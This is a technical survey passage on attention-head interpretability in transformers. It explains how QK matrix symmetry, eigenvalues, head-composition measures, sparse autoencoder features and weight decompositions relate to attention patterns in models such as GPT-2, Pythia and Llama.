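Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which stays the same if one swaps its rows and columns, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign:

M = M_S + M_A, where M_S = ½(M + Mᵀ) and M_A = ½(M − Mᵀ)

For two vectors x and y, the scores in the two directions are

xᵀMy = xᵀM_S y + xᵀM_A y

yᵀMx = xᵀM_S y − xᵀM_A y

M_S therefore contributes the same amount whichever vector is the query, while M_A's contribution changes sign when x and y swap roles. If x and y are the same vector, M_A contributes nothing, so only M_S can make a head attend to copies of the current token.

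The matrix in the earlier two-dimensional example had a single 2 in its first row and second column. With semicolons between rows, it splits into

[0 2; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0] + [0 1; −1 0]

The symmetric part adds 1 to the score for a attending to b and 1 to the score for b attending to a. The antisymmetric part adds 1 to the first score and −1 to the second, so the totals are 2 and 0.

If M is symmetric, two vectors would get the same score if they swapped places in the text. The head still can't attend to later positions, because the causal mask hides them.

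Li's simpler measure, dir_frac, is the size of the antisymmetric part relative to the whole matrix:

dir_frac = ‖M_A‖ / ‖M‖

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The squared norms of the two parts add up to the squared norm of M, so dir_frac is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for an antisymmetric one. In the example, dir_frac is √(2/4), or about 0.707.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, use an equivalent symmetry score that runs from −1 to 1:

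s = (‖M_S‖² − ‖M_A‖²) / ‖M‖² = 1 − 2 dir_frac²

One comparison of QK matrices covers types of model rather than types of head. Encoder-only models such as BERT, in which every position can attend in both directions, consistently have more symmetric QK matrices than decoder-only models such as GPT. The proposed explanation is that training changes the QK matrix, M, differently in the two types. Each time a model uses token j to help predict token i, training adds a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ to M. An encoder also uses token i to predict token j, which adds a multiple of the transpose, xⱼxᵢᵀ. If the two coefficients are similar, the sum of the two terms is nearly symmetric. A decoder never predicts an earlier token from a later one, so the second term is missing.

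Saponati and colleagues computed these scores from weights alone and compared them across models and stages of training, not with recorded attention. Their results show that the training objective affects M, but they don't show what any particular head does. They also define a "directionality" score, which compares M's largest rows with its largest columns and is largely unrelated to dir_frac.

### What eigenvalues add

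An eigenvector of M is a nonzero vector that M only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The matrix [0 1; 1 0] leaves (1, 1) unchanged and flips (1, −1), so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The matrix [0 1; −1 0] rotates every vector by a right angle, so it has no real eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers √−1 and −√−1.

Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, and the non-zero eigenvalues of antisymmetric matrices are all imaginary. Most QK matrices are neither, and some of their eigenvalues are complex numbers with a real and an imaginary part. These come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which M rotates vectors. Li's second measure, D_head, is the imaginary share of the eigenvalues λ:

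D_head = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|

Two matrices with the same dir_frac can have different values of D_head, because dir_frac measures only how much asymmetry there is, while D_head measures whether that asymmetry amounts to rotation. For example, [3 2; −2 3] and [3 4; 0 1] both have the antisymmetric part [0 2; −2 0], and the squared entries of each matrix sum to 26, so both have a dir_frac of √(8/26), or 0.55. The first has eigenvalues 3 ± 2√−1, which give a D_head of 0.55. The second has eigenvalues 3 and 1, which give a D_head of 0. It has no rotation because its symmetric part stretches one direction much more than the other.

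A positive real eigenvalue marks a direction that the head matches with itself, so Li also computes the share of the total eigenvalue size that comes from positive eigenvalues.

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, derive a link between eigenvalues and how narrowly a head attends. They multiply M by the covariance matrix of the steps between successive token vectors, and compute

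ξ = (sum of eigenvalues) / √(sum of squared eigenvalues)

Four eigenvalues of 1 give ξ = 4/2 = 2, the most that four eigenvalues can give. Two of 1 and two of −1 give ξ = 0. In this theory, attention concentrates on a few tokens when ξ is far from zero and the eigenvalues are large enough, but spreads almost evenly when ξ is near zero. If the eigenvalues are small, attention favours tokens late in the text when ξ is large and positive, and early tokens when it is large and negative.

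The theory assumes that token vectors follow a random walk, each equal to the one before plus noise, so the latest tokens resemble the query most and a head that matches similar vectors will favour them. But in real text, a word can resemble one from three pages earlier more than its neighbour. The derivation also assumes a symmetric M. The suggested workaround for any other M is to replace it with its symmetric part, which discards everything that dir_frac measures. Bao and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia text relate the eigenvalues to model performance but don't compare predicted with recorded attention.

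### What an untrained matrix scores

An untrained head has a dir_frac of about 0.707, so a score of 0.6 is not evidence that a head is strongly directional. ‖M_S‖² − ‖M_A‖² equals the sum of each entry of M times its mirror image across the diagonal. If W_Q and W_K contain independent random numbers, mirror-image entries are uncorrelated, so the positive and negative products roughly cancel. Each part then has about half of the squared norm, which makes dir_frac about √½.

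For GPT-2, Li uses a stricter baseline that keeps each head's singular values but gives it random query and key directions. Under this baseline, heads average 0.707 on dir_frac and 0.608 on D_head. Of the 144 trained heads, 140 differ from their own baseline on dir_frac by more than two standard deviations. A cluster of heads, mostly in the first layer, falls well below the baseline on both measures, so training made these heads more symmetric than they would be by chance.

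*Small Singular Values Matter* applies the same logic to transformer weight matrices in general. It treats agreement with random-matrix theory as a sign of randomness and departures from it as a sign of learning. It finds departures among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. But a departure shows only that training shaped the matrix, and linking it to a type of head requires recording the head's attention patterns while the model runs.

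### GPT-2's 144 heads

Li recorded each GPT-2 head's attention on repeated sequences of random tokens and scored the head for previous-token, induction and duplicate-token behaviour. Duplicate-token behaviour means attending to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The table gives Spearman correlations across heads.

| Number computed from M | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
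| dir_frac | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Share of positive eigenvalues | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

The result for duplicate-token heads fits the algebra, because these heads match a token with itself and only the symmetric part can do that. Previous-token heads have the opposite tendency.

Induction heads turned out to be symmetric, contradicting Li's preregistered prediction that they would be directional. An induction head has to find a position whose *preceding* token matches the current one, which looks like an asymmetric task. But by the time it runs, a previous-token head has usually copied the preceding token's identity into each position, so the induction head only has to match a token with a copy of itself. Li had written down this alternative before computing the correlations, so it isn't purely an after-the-fact explanation, and a separate check of how the heads feed one another supports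 it. Because duplicate-token heads are also symmetric, dir_frac alone can't distinguish them from induction heads. The two types differ in what earlier layers have written into the keys, which M doesn't show.

These correlations are too weak to classify individual heads reliably, but they are probably not just sampling noise. Even if the 144 heads carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the low end of the range given earlier, the weakest of the three dir_frac correlations (+0.47) would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.76, which excludes zero.

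As a control, Li correlated dir_frac with a measure of how strongly each head's OV matrix copies tokens. The correlation was 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. So dir_frac, which is computed from M, relates to where GPT-2's heads attend but apparently not to whether they copy tokens.

### From asymmetric weights to asymmetric scores

An asymmetric M might still produce symmetric scores if the vectors in real text avoid the directions in which it is asymmetric. Li measured the asymmetry of GPT-2's scores on real inputs and found that it correlated with dir_frac at 0.66. The weights therefore predict fairly well, though far from perfectly, which heads have asymmetric scores.

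Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, make a similar comparison for 1,776 heads in five models (BERT-base, Pythia-410M and three sizes of GPT-2). They split both M and the table of scores between all pairs of positions in six texts into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The symmetric part of the scores is usually larger. The antisymmetric part exceeds it in only 48 of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads and 17 of Pythia's 384.

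They also count how many independent patterns the antisymmetric part contains, by dividing the sum of its singular values by the largest. In the GPT-2 models and Pythia, layer averages on real text run from 2.0 to 5.2. The same count for the weights is two to seven times as high. Some gap is expected, because M has to cover every vector the model might produce, while one short text supplies only a few of them. Because of this gap, using M to estimate how complex a head's scores are on a given text can give a figure that is much too high.

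The two counts change with depth in broadly similar ways. In Pythia, the count on text falls from 3.9 in the first layer to 2.0 in the last, and the count for the weights falls from 10–13 over most of the model to 5–8 in the final layers. They match less closely in GPT-2, where the count on text dips in the early-middle layers but the count for the weights rises.

For GPT-2 and Pythia, the split of the scores also includes pairs that the causal mask removes. For example, the symmetric part of the score between positions 5 and 9 depends on position 5's score for position 9, which the model never uses. Jamil and Kapadia also don't sort heads by behaviour, so their comparison connects weights to scores but not to types of head.

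### Seven models and three position schemes

Li repeated the previous-token analysis in the seven models listed earlier, and the results differed by position scheme. Below, the second column of numbers gives the correlation between D_head and previous-token behaviour over all heads, and the third gives the median D_head percentile, within the model, of the five strongest previous-token heads.

| Model | Positions | dir_frac, all heads | D_head, all heads | D_head percentile, top five |
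| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | learned | +0.47 | +0.29 | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | +0.08 | +0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | +0.35 | +0.41 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | +0.13 | +0.25 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE, 25% | +0.57 | +0.62 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE, 25% | +0.31 | +0.60 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE, 100% | +0.32 | +0.38 | 0.79 |

Across all heads, D_head correlates positively with previous-token behaviour in every model. But the strongest previous-token heads have unusually high D_head values only in the three RoPE models. In the other four, their values are near or below the 25th percentile. GPT-Neo has a higher overall correlation than Llama, but its strongest previous-token heads have the lowest percentile in the table.

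This is possible because five heads have little effect on a correlation computed over hundreds of heads. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and D_head puts 95 of them in the right order but ranks the five strongest previous-token heads last. Spearman's rho would still be 0.71. Most heads give the previous token almost no attention, so rho mostly depends on tiny differences among heads that are not previous-token heads.

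After controlling for dir_frac, the correlation between D_head and previous-token behaviour in GPT-2 is +0.25 among heads with a previous-token score of at most 0.05, and −0.63 among the rest. The overall figure of −0.21 combines these opposite trends. In OPT the overall figure is +0.35, but it is −0.18 among heads above the same threshold. Li therefore bases the main conclusion on the strongest heads.

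The dir_frac column also varies by model. dir_frac is a poor guide to previous-token behaviour in OPT and BLOOM, where the correlations are only 0.08 and 0.13, although Li describes it as a guide to head function across architectures.

The three RoPE models rank above the four with other position schemes, whether one compares the top one, three, five or ten heads from each. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.029, the lowest possible with seven models, and the two-sided value is 0.057. Query size doesn't explain the split, since GPT-2, OPT and Pythia-410m all use 64 numbers per query. The pattern is clear in these models, but it needs testing in more families, because two of the three RoPE models belong to the Pythia family and only one model uses ALiBi.

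### Why RoPE makes M rotational

There is a good mathematical reason to expect the split. With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of adjacent positions, which a symmetric M can do. The score for position 7 attending to position 8 would then equal the score for position 8 attending to position 7, but the mask hides position 8 from position 7. With ALiBi, M only has to lower the score of the query's own position, because the distance penalty then favours the previous token. A symmetric M can do this by penalising keys that resemble the query.

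A RoPE head can attend to the previous token if its queries equal its keys turned back by one step, as in Barbero and colleagues' construction. In the notation used earlier, W_Q = R(−1) W_K, and therefore

M = W_Qᵀ W_K = W_Kᵀ R(1) W_K

M now contains the rotation R(1). In the simplest case, where W_K W_Kᵀ is a multiple of the identity, the non-zero eigenvalues of M are multiples of those of R(1). A plane with speed ω contributes a pair of eigenvalues whose imaginary share is |sin ω|, which is 0.84 at speed 1 and 0.01 at speed 0.01. Previous-token heads depend on the fast planes, so their M should be rotational.

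Li tested this explanation with a more direct measure, rope_imag_frac. It is the share of a head's RoPE-dependent weights that makes a key some distance back score differently from the same key equally far ahead. Across heads, it correlates with previous-token behaviour at +0.53 in Pythia-410m, +0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and +0.50 in Llama. Li also computed a sham version of the measure for the three models with learned positions, and it did not correlate significantly with previous-token behaviour.

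Controlling for rope_imag_frac and for which planes a head uses removes 61%, 38% and 98% of what D_head adds to dir_frac in the three RoPE models. Using ranks throughout reduces these figures to 47%, 10% and 70%. Scrambling which numbers RoPE pairs together leaves M unchanged, but the scrambled controls still remove about a third of the effect in the Pythia models. Much of the reduction in the Pythia models therefore comes from which weights RoPE acts on at all, and less from the exact rotations.

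Even in RoPE models, the strongest previous-token heads are no more rotational than chance. Their D_head of about 0.61 and dir_frac of about 0.70 are close to the values for random matrices. They rank high on D_head because training has lowered the median to between 0.40 and 0.45. A head that training had barely changed would have similar values, so a high D_head can suggest that a head is a previous-token head but can't confirm it.

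Li also tested how well D_head separates heads with a previous-token score above 0.2 from the rest. The results are equivalent to an AUROC of 0.72 in Pythia-410m and 0.80 in Pythia-1.4B. In Llama, with a threshold of 0.1, the equivalent is about 0.65. Among the heads above the threshold, D_head doesn't indicate which attend more to the previous token.

### Does the signature appear before the behaviour?

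If a head's weights took on a recognisable form before the head began to behave in a certain way, one could predict its future type during training. Li looked for such a form in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, using 22 public checkpoints (saved copies) of each model from between the start of training and step 143,000. For each model, Li picked the strongest previous-token head at the end of training and traced it back through the earlier checkpoints.

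For the first half-billion tokens of training, every head stays close to the random baseline, giving the previous token almost no special attention. Attention to the previous token then develops abruptly. In both models, the head that becomes the previous-token head scores 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same interval, its rope_imag_frac rises from the bottom 4% of the model's heads to the top 10%.

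Li concludes that the signature and the behaviour appear together, since the checkpoints are too far apart to show which comes first. If one does come first, it is more likely the behaviour, because at step 512 the head already gave the previous token over a third of its attention while its rope_imag_frac was still among the lowest in the model. A search at that step for future previous-token heads with high rope_imag_frac would have excluded this head.

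The median D_head falls later still. Between about 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens, long after the previous-token heads have formed, it drops from 0.61 to 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other. A previous-token head therefore stands out on D_head mainly because the other heads keep changing. These observations can't show whether a head needs a rotational M to work, so Li also trained small models with parts of M suppressed.

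Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports an earlier signal, but in heads' outputs rather than their weights. Xu runs a model on many texts, collects a head's output at a chosen position in each, and measures how many directions the outputs span. A value near 1 means the head writes in much the same direction whatever the text. For three heads in Pythia 1B (an induction head, a previous-token head and a head that attends to the first token), this number was already elevated by the checkpoint at which the head acquired its attention pattern.

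The two findings are compatible, because a head's outputs depend on the text and on every earlier layer, neither of which appears in M. A high value early in training is also ambiguous, because untrained heads spread their attention over all positions. Some first-layer heads in Pythia start at about 60 for this reason, then fall as they specialise. Xu therefore adds up the signal over all of training, but the total still indicates only that a head does something that depends on the text. In the models with about a billion parameters, general-purpose heads from the first two layers rank above the induction heads by this total. Xu has to look at where each head attends to assign it a type.

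Xu also trained a model of 51 million parameters to retrieve a code word, repeating the training from six different random seeds. All six copies learned the task, but each used different heads, so the architecture doesn't determine which head performs a given role. The starting weights may help determine it, but in the two Pythia models that Li followed, the summary numbers didn't predict which head would become the previous-token head.

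## Can weights predict attention in deeper layers?

Beyond GPT-2's first layer, the embeddings alone no longer determine the attention scores, because each position's vector also includes the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. The input to a head in layer 5, counting from 0, is the sum of 67 sources: two embeddings, the outputs of 60 earlier heads and the outputs of five MLP layers. The score is the product of a query and a key, so it expands into 4,489 terms, one for each pairing of a source in the query with a source in the key. Only four of these terms involve just the embeddings.

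The weights still determine part of each term. Suppose an earlier head attended from position j to position k with weight A(j, k). It added A(j, k) W_OV xₖ to position j, where W_OV is its OV matrix and xₖ is the vector it read at position k. Leaving out normalisation, this adds

xᵢᵀ (M W_OV) xₖ × A(j, k)

to the later head's score for j. One can compute the matrix M W_OV without any text. But A(j, k) and xₖ depend on the text, and xₖ may already include the outputs of even earlier heads.

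Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to use the weights to find which earlier heads feed a later head's queries or keys. The other is to replace token embeddings with learned features, which describe what a position contains partway through the model.

### Which earlier heads feed a later head?

Elhage and colleagues measured the connection between two heads with a composition score. For an earlier head with OV matrix W_OV and a later head with QK matrix M, the scores on the key side and the query side are

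K-composition = ‖M W_OV‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Q-composition = ‖Mᵀ W_OV‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV‖)

The bars again stand for the Frobenius norm. The query side uses Mᵀ because the query multiplies M from the left. Dividing by the two norms keeps a head with large weights from scoring high with every partner.

A score of 0 means that what the earlier head writes has no effect on the later head's keys (or queries). In GPT-2, two matrices with random orientations would score about 1/√768, or 0.036. High scores are harder to interpret because the maximum depends on how many directions the heads use. The score would be 1 if each head used a single direction and the two directions matched, but only 1/8 if each head used 64 directions equally and all of them matched.

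Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the composition score depends too much on each head's strongest directions. For example, suppose the earlier head writes along two directions with strengths 10 and 1, and the later head's keys read along two directions with the same strengths. The composition score is 100/101, or 0.99, if the heads share only their strong directions, but 1/101, or 0.01, if they share only their weak ones.

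Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the strengths. In GPT-2, a head can write along 64 independent directions out of 768, and its query and key weights each read along 64. These sets of directions are subspaces, and the kernel measures how much two of them overlap:

PK = Σ cos² θₘ = ‖Uᵀ U′‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace the earlier head writes to, and the columns of U′ do the same for the subspace the later head reads from. The θₘ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, the second is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. PK is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 64 for identical ones, and 10 for subspaces that share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular. In the example with strengths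 10 and 1, PK is 1 in both cases.

Random subspaces of this size would have a PK of about 5.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. PK varies more than that between real heads, even for pairings that should carry little information, such as one head's values with a later head's outputs. A PK of 6 is therefore weaker evidence of a connection than the formula suggests.

Ignoring how strongly each head uses a direction may be a mistake. If two heads share a direction that both barely use, the earlier head will hardly change the later head's scores. The projection kernel measures how much two heads could communicate, so experiments are needed to test whether it finds real connections better.

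### Recovering a known circuit

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both measures on heads involved in indirect object identification. In this task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out in 2023 how GPT-2 small does this. Name mover heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, while S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads help detect the repetition.

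Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled some further previous-token and induction heads, which brought the total to 36 of the model's 144 heads. They then ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by each measure and checked whether labelled heads appeared near the top. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of selected heads that have labels and recall is the share of labelled heads that are selected. A random order would score about 0.25 in GPT-2, since a quarter of the heads have labels.

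| Model | Side of the later head | Projection kernel | Composition score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| GPT-2 small | keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| BLOOM-560M | queries | 0.358 | 0.151 |
| BLOOM-560M | keys | 0.283 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | queries | 0.247 | 0.140 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | keys | 0.369 | 0.275 |

The projection kernel does better in every row, and on GPT-2's query side the composition score is no better than chance. However, the test checks only whether a measure finds labelled heads, not whether it finds the right links between them, so a pair of labelled heads counts as a success even if the two have no known connection.

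Some of the kernel's strongest links in GPT-2 match known relations between heads. On the query side, the top 20 include links from an S-inhibition head, 8.10 (layer 8, head 10), to a name mover and two backup name movers. On the key side, they include links from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. But even the top 30 leave out some known relations. For instance, the kernel is small between the outputs of duplicate-token or induction heads and the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

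Over all pairs in GPT-2, the two measures mostly agree, with a Spearman correlation of 0.885 for queries and 0.844 for keys. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to −0.251 and −0.110. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the measures behave differently for high-scoring pairs. But part of the drop comes from the selection, which excludes pairs that are low on both measures, and those pairs account for much of the overall agreement.

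### From a connection to an attention pattern

A strong connection between two heads shows that the first can affect the second's attention, but not where the second will attend. Predicting that also requires knowing what information the first head moves. For example, if an induction head's keys depend on a previous-token head's output, we can predict that the induction head will attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

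Li checked this connection by measuring the overlap between each induction head's QK matrix and the OV matrices of all earlier heads. In GPT-2, the known previous-token head, 4.11, ranked first for all three induction heads tested, out of 60, 60 and 72 earlier heads. In Pythia-410m, head 5.2 ranked first for all three induction heads tested, out of 128, 160 and 176 earlier heads. A given head has a 1 in 60 probability of ranking first among 60 by chance.

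These ranks are strong evidence that the induction heads can read the previous-token heads' output, but weaker evidence of a special connection, because many heads may be able to read head 4.11 easily. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that 4.11's output overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads. Only head 4.7 ranked higher on their measure of how often a head is the best-matching source for later heads' keys.

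Head 4.7 is also the best example of using connections between heads to make a new prediction about attention. Its value weights overlap with what many earlier heads write, and its output overlaps with what many later heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues reasoned that such a head might relay information at a single position, which would require each position to attend to itself. They recorded the head's attention and found this pattern, although most of the other heads that show it are in early layers. This is one successful guess about a simple pattern. They don't know what the head's relay adds, since the residual stream already carries information from layer to layer.

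Both measures also leave out the MLP layers. If an MLP transforms an earlier head's output before a later head reads it, the later head can depend heavily on the earlier one without the two sharing any directions.

### Scores between features

Using features avoids tracing every earlier head. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. For two features f and g, the score through a head in the next layer is the static factor v_fᵀ M v_g described earlier, divided by the square root of the query vector's dimension. These scores are the feature version of the first-layer token table. If "first name" and "title before a name" have a high score in some head, a position containing a first name should attend to one containing a title.

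Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed these scores for every pair of features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features per layer, so each head's table of scores has 268 million entries. They then applied softmax to each row to simulate an attention pattern in which each query feature divides its attention among all features in the dictionary.

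The simulation shows two kinds of feature, query specialists and key hubs. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten or fewer key features in at least one head. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten query features that attend to it most. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and 0.9% in Llama.

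The simulation differs a lot from real attention. It gives each position one feature, whereas a real position contains many, with different strengths. In the simulation, each key feature competes against the whole dictionary, but Liu and Deng estimate that only a few hundred features might be active in a real text. All three models use RoPE, but the formula leaves out its rotations, so the scores apply to a query and a key at the same position. A feature that should attend to the previous token and one that should attend fifty tokens back would look alike.

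Some of these differences may explain why Llama has so few specialists. Its dictionary has 32,768 features, so each one competes with twice as many others. Liu and Deng also suggest that a larger dictionary may split one feature into several weaker ones, each with a lower score. But their derivation leaves out the normalisation they apply to each feature in the experiments, which would restore a shortened copy of a feature to full length and cancel the effect.

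One pattern in the simulation does match a known fact about attention. In both Gemma models, the number of flagged features rises and falls with a period of two layers. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that can attend only within a local window and layers that can attend to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and its number of flagged features doesn't show the two-layer pattern.

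### Do flagged features affect real attention?

Liu and Deng's main evidence comes from removing features rather than comparing simulated attention patterns with recorded ones. For each flagged feature, they took the text that activates it most, subtracted the feature from the residual stream at the position where it peaks, and measured attention in the head identified from the weights. They did the same with an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a direction vector of similar length.

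Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern at its position by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer. Removing an unflagged feature changed it by a median of 0.00004 to 0.0017. The query specialist had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs in every layer tested. Removing a key hub changed the average attention from later positions by a median of 0.0001 to 0.003, and the hub had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs.

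These relative differences are large, but most of the changes are small. In 16 of the 18 layers tested for query specialists, the median KL divergence was at most 0.06, which means that no more than about 17% of the attention moved. A feature with 95% of its simulated attention on ten keys therefore has much less control over a real pattern than over its simulated one, which isn't surprising for one feature among many.

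The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between flagged and unflagged features. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the features' directions, but they subtracted each direction multiplied by how active the feature was. They chose each text because the flagged feature was most active there, whereas the unflagged feature only had to be active. Some of the gap could therefore come from subtracting a larger vector for the flagged feature.

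The tests also don't check which keys gained or lost attention, because KL divergence measures the size of a change and the medians for key hubs ignore its sign. The results support the prediction that a feature matters to a head's attention, but the more specific prediction from the simulated pattern, about which features attend to which, remains largely untested.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

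Another approach is to break the query and key matrices themselves into small parts. Each part reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one vector into the head's queries or keys. Let z_a(i) be how strongly query part a responds at position i, z_b(j) how strongly key part b responds at position j, and w_a and w_b what the two parts write. The score is then a sum over pairs of parts:

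score(i, j) = Σ z_a(i) × z_b(j) × (w_aᵀ w_b)

The last factor is static, since it depends only on the weights. The other two depend on the text.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, obtain the parts by approximating each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each part, which they call a bottleneck unit, therefore connects to only a few entries of the residual stream and a few entries of the queries or keys. By default, the method uses sample text to determine which errors matter most. A version that uses only the weights also works, at least for an MLP matrix. At 75% sparsity, it reproduces that matrix more closely than the default does (an error of 0.366 against 0.415), but the default better preserves the model's behaviour.

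One search for important attention interactions in GPT-2 small started with the weights. In each of the 144 heads, it kept the 16 query units and 16 key units that write the largest vectors, then selected the five query-key pairs with the largest static factors, positive or negative. Testing these pairs on three prompts took 2,160 evaluations.

The clearest response was in head 3 of layer 9, on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". The selected pair lowered the score of the first token, "When", and raised the scores of most later keys. Its contribution averaged +4.26 over all the query–key positions in the prompt. When Yan and colleagues removed the query unit, attention shifted to "When". One attention weight changed by 0.775, and the mean KL divergence from the pattern before removal was 2.5. Replacing the original weights with the sparse version had changed the pattern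 by only 0.04.

The example shows that a static search can lead to a unit with a large effect on attention. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Yan and colleagues chose the clearest of 2,160 evaluations and don't summarise the rest. Removing the query unit also removes its interactions with every other key unit in the head, so the selected pair may account for only part of the shift.

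### Static and data-dependent interactions

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, more closely compare what the weights predict with what happens on text. They trained a decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition splits every weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. Training favours decompositions in which each token needs only a few subcomponents and removing any combination of the others doesn't change the output much. To enforce the second condition, training searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

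In layer 1, the second of the four, only 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents are in regular use, which leaves 720 pairs to examine at each distance, compared with hundreds of millions of feature pairs in a sparse autoencoder. Most of these subcomponents write to several heads, so a single pair can affect attention in all of those heads.

For a query subcomponent that reads direction r_a and writes w_a, and a key subcomponent that reads r_b and writes w_b, the two measures of interaction are

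static(a, b, j − i) = ± |r_a| |r_b| × w_aᵀ R(j − i) w_b

data-dependent(a, b, i, j) = (r_a · xᵢ)(r_b · xⱼ) × w_aᵀ R(j − i) w_b

R is RoPE's rotation, so both measures can vary with distance. The data-dependent interactions for all pairs add up to the attention score, apart from whatever the decomposition leaves out. The static measure replaces the actual responses with the lengths of the read directions. Only its sign depends on data, since it comes from how the two subcomponents usually respond on text. Bushnaq and colleagues standardise the static values within each head because each head has its own softmax.

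Before that standardisation, the static measure limits how much a pair of subcomponents can contribute to the attention score. The response r_a · xᵢ can't exceed |r_a| times the length of xᵢ, and the model normalises its vectors to similar lengths before the heads read them. A pair with a low static value therefore can't contribute much on any text, while one with a high value contributes a lot only if both positions contain what the subcomponents respond to.

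How closely the measures agree should therefore depend on how often both subcomponents respond, and three examples from layer 1 fit that expectation. In the first, query subcomponent 316 matters on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. In several heads, their static interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, which predicts attention to recent tokens. The recorded patterns match this prediction. One head gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, and others give it a smaller but substantial share. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduces attention to recent tokens across these heads, while removing any other query subcomponent barely changes it.

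Key subcomponent 119 is more selective. It responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and matters on 16% of tokens. Its static interaction with query subcomponent 316 is strongest at longer distances, which suggests that heads will attend to an earlier boundary in the text. On real prompts, the pair contributes to attention on full stops, commas and line breaks. But some heads attend only to nearby boundaries, possibly because other pairs give higher scores to other keys, an effect that the static value of one pair doesn't capture.

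The third example involves query subcomponent 308, which responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It has strong static interactions with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mostly to "there". These interactions are strongest in head 3 and weaker in head 5. When the model runs on text, the interaction with "it" is also large in head 3, small in head 5 and almost absent elsewhere. The weights therefore correctly predict which heads connect "is" to an earlier "it".

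The weights don't predict when the connection will matter. Query subcomponent 308 responds to most linking verbs, but it usually affects the output only if "it", "there" or a similar word came before. In recorded interactions, a verb late in a passage also sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, a mistake that can't be seen from the static value.

Bushnaq and colleagues show this agreement in individual cases but don't give a correlation over all 720 pairs. The cases also come from a layer with only one layer below it. Even so, this is the best evidence that static interactions can predict attention beyond the first layer, because the recorded patterns match the predictions in distance, head and content.

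### Explaining a score without predicting it

In Anthropic's QK attributions, Kamath and colleagues instead start with the score recorded on a given prompt and split it into one term per pair of features, plus bias and error terms. These terms can show why a head attended where it did. But they add up to the score by construction, so they don't test a prediction of how much it attended.

The two methods differ in their use of feature strengths. Liu and Deng consider every feature in the dictionary, whether or not a text activates it. Kamath and colleagues run the model, keep the active features, and multiply each static factor by the recorded strengths of its two features. A large static factor contributes nothing if either feature is absent, so the terms for one prompt can be very different from the largest factors in the table.

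When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attributions suggest that the induction heads combine two rules, one for attending to any name and another for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle name features in the keys stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it predicted generic aunts' names instead.

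Attributions can also correct a head's label. The heads that copy information from "Aunt" to the following "Sally" look like previous-token heads, but the largest terms in their scores come from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. At least on this prompt, content contributes to a pattern that one might have attributed to position. Kamath and colleagues left position out of the analysis, so they can't compare its contribution with that of content.

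With "Aunt Mary Sue", two interactions contribute separately to attention. "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" matches itself across the query and the key. The mixed pairs contribute little. A single number for how strongly the two positions connect would not show this structure.

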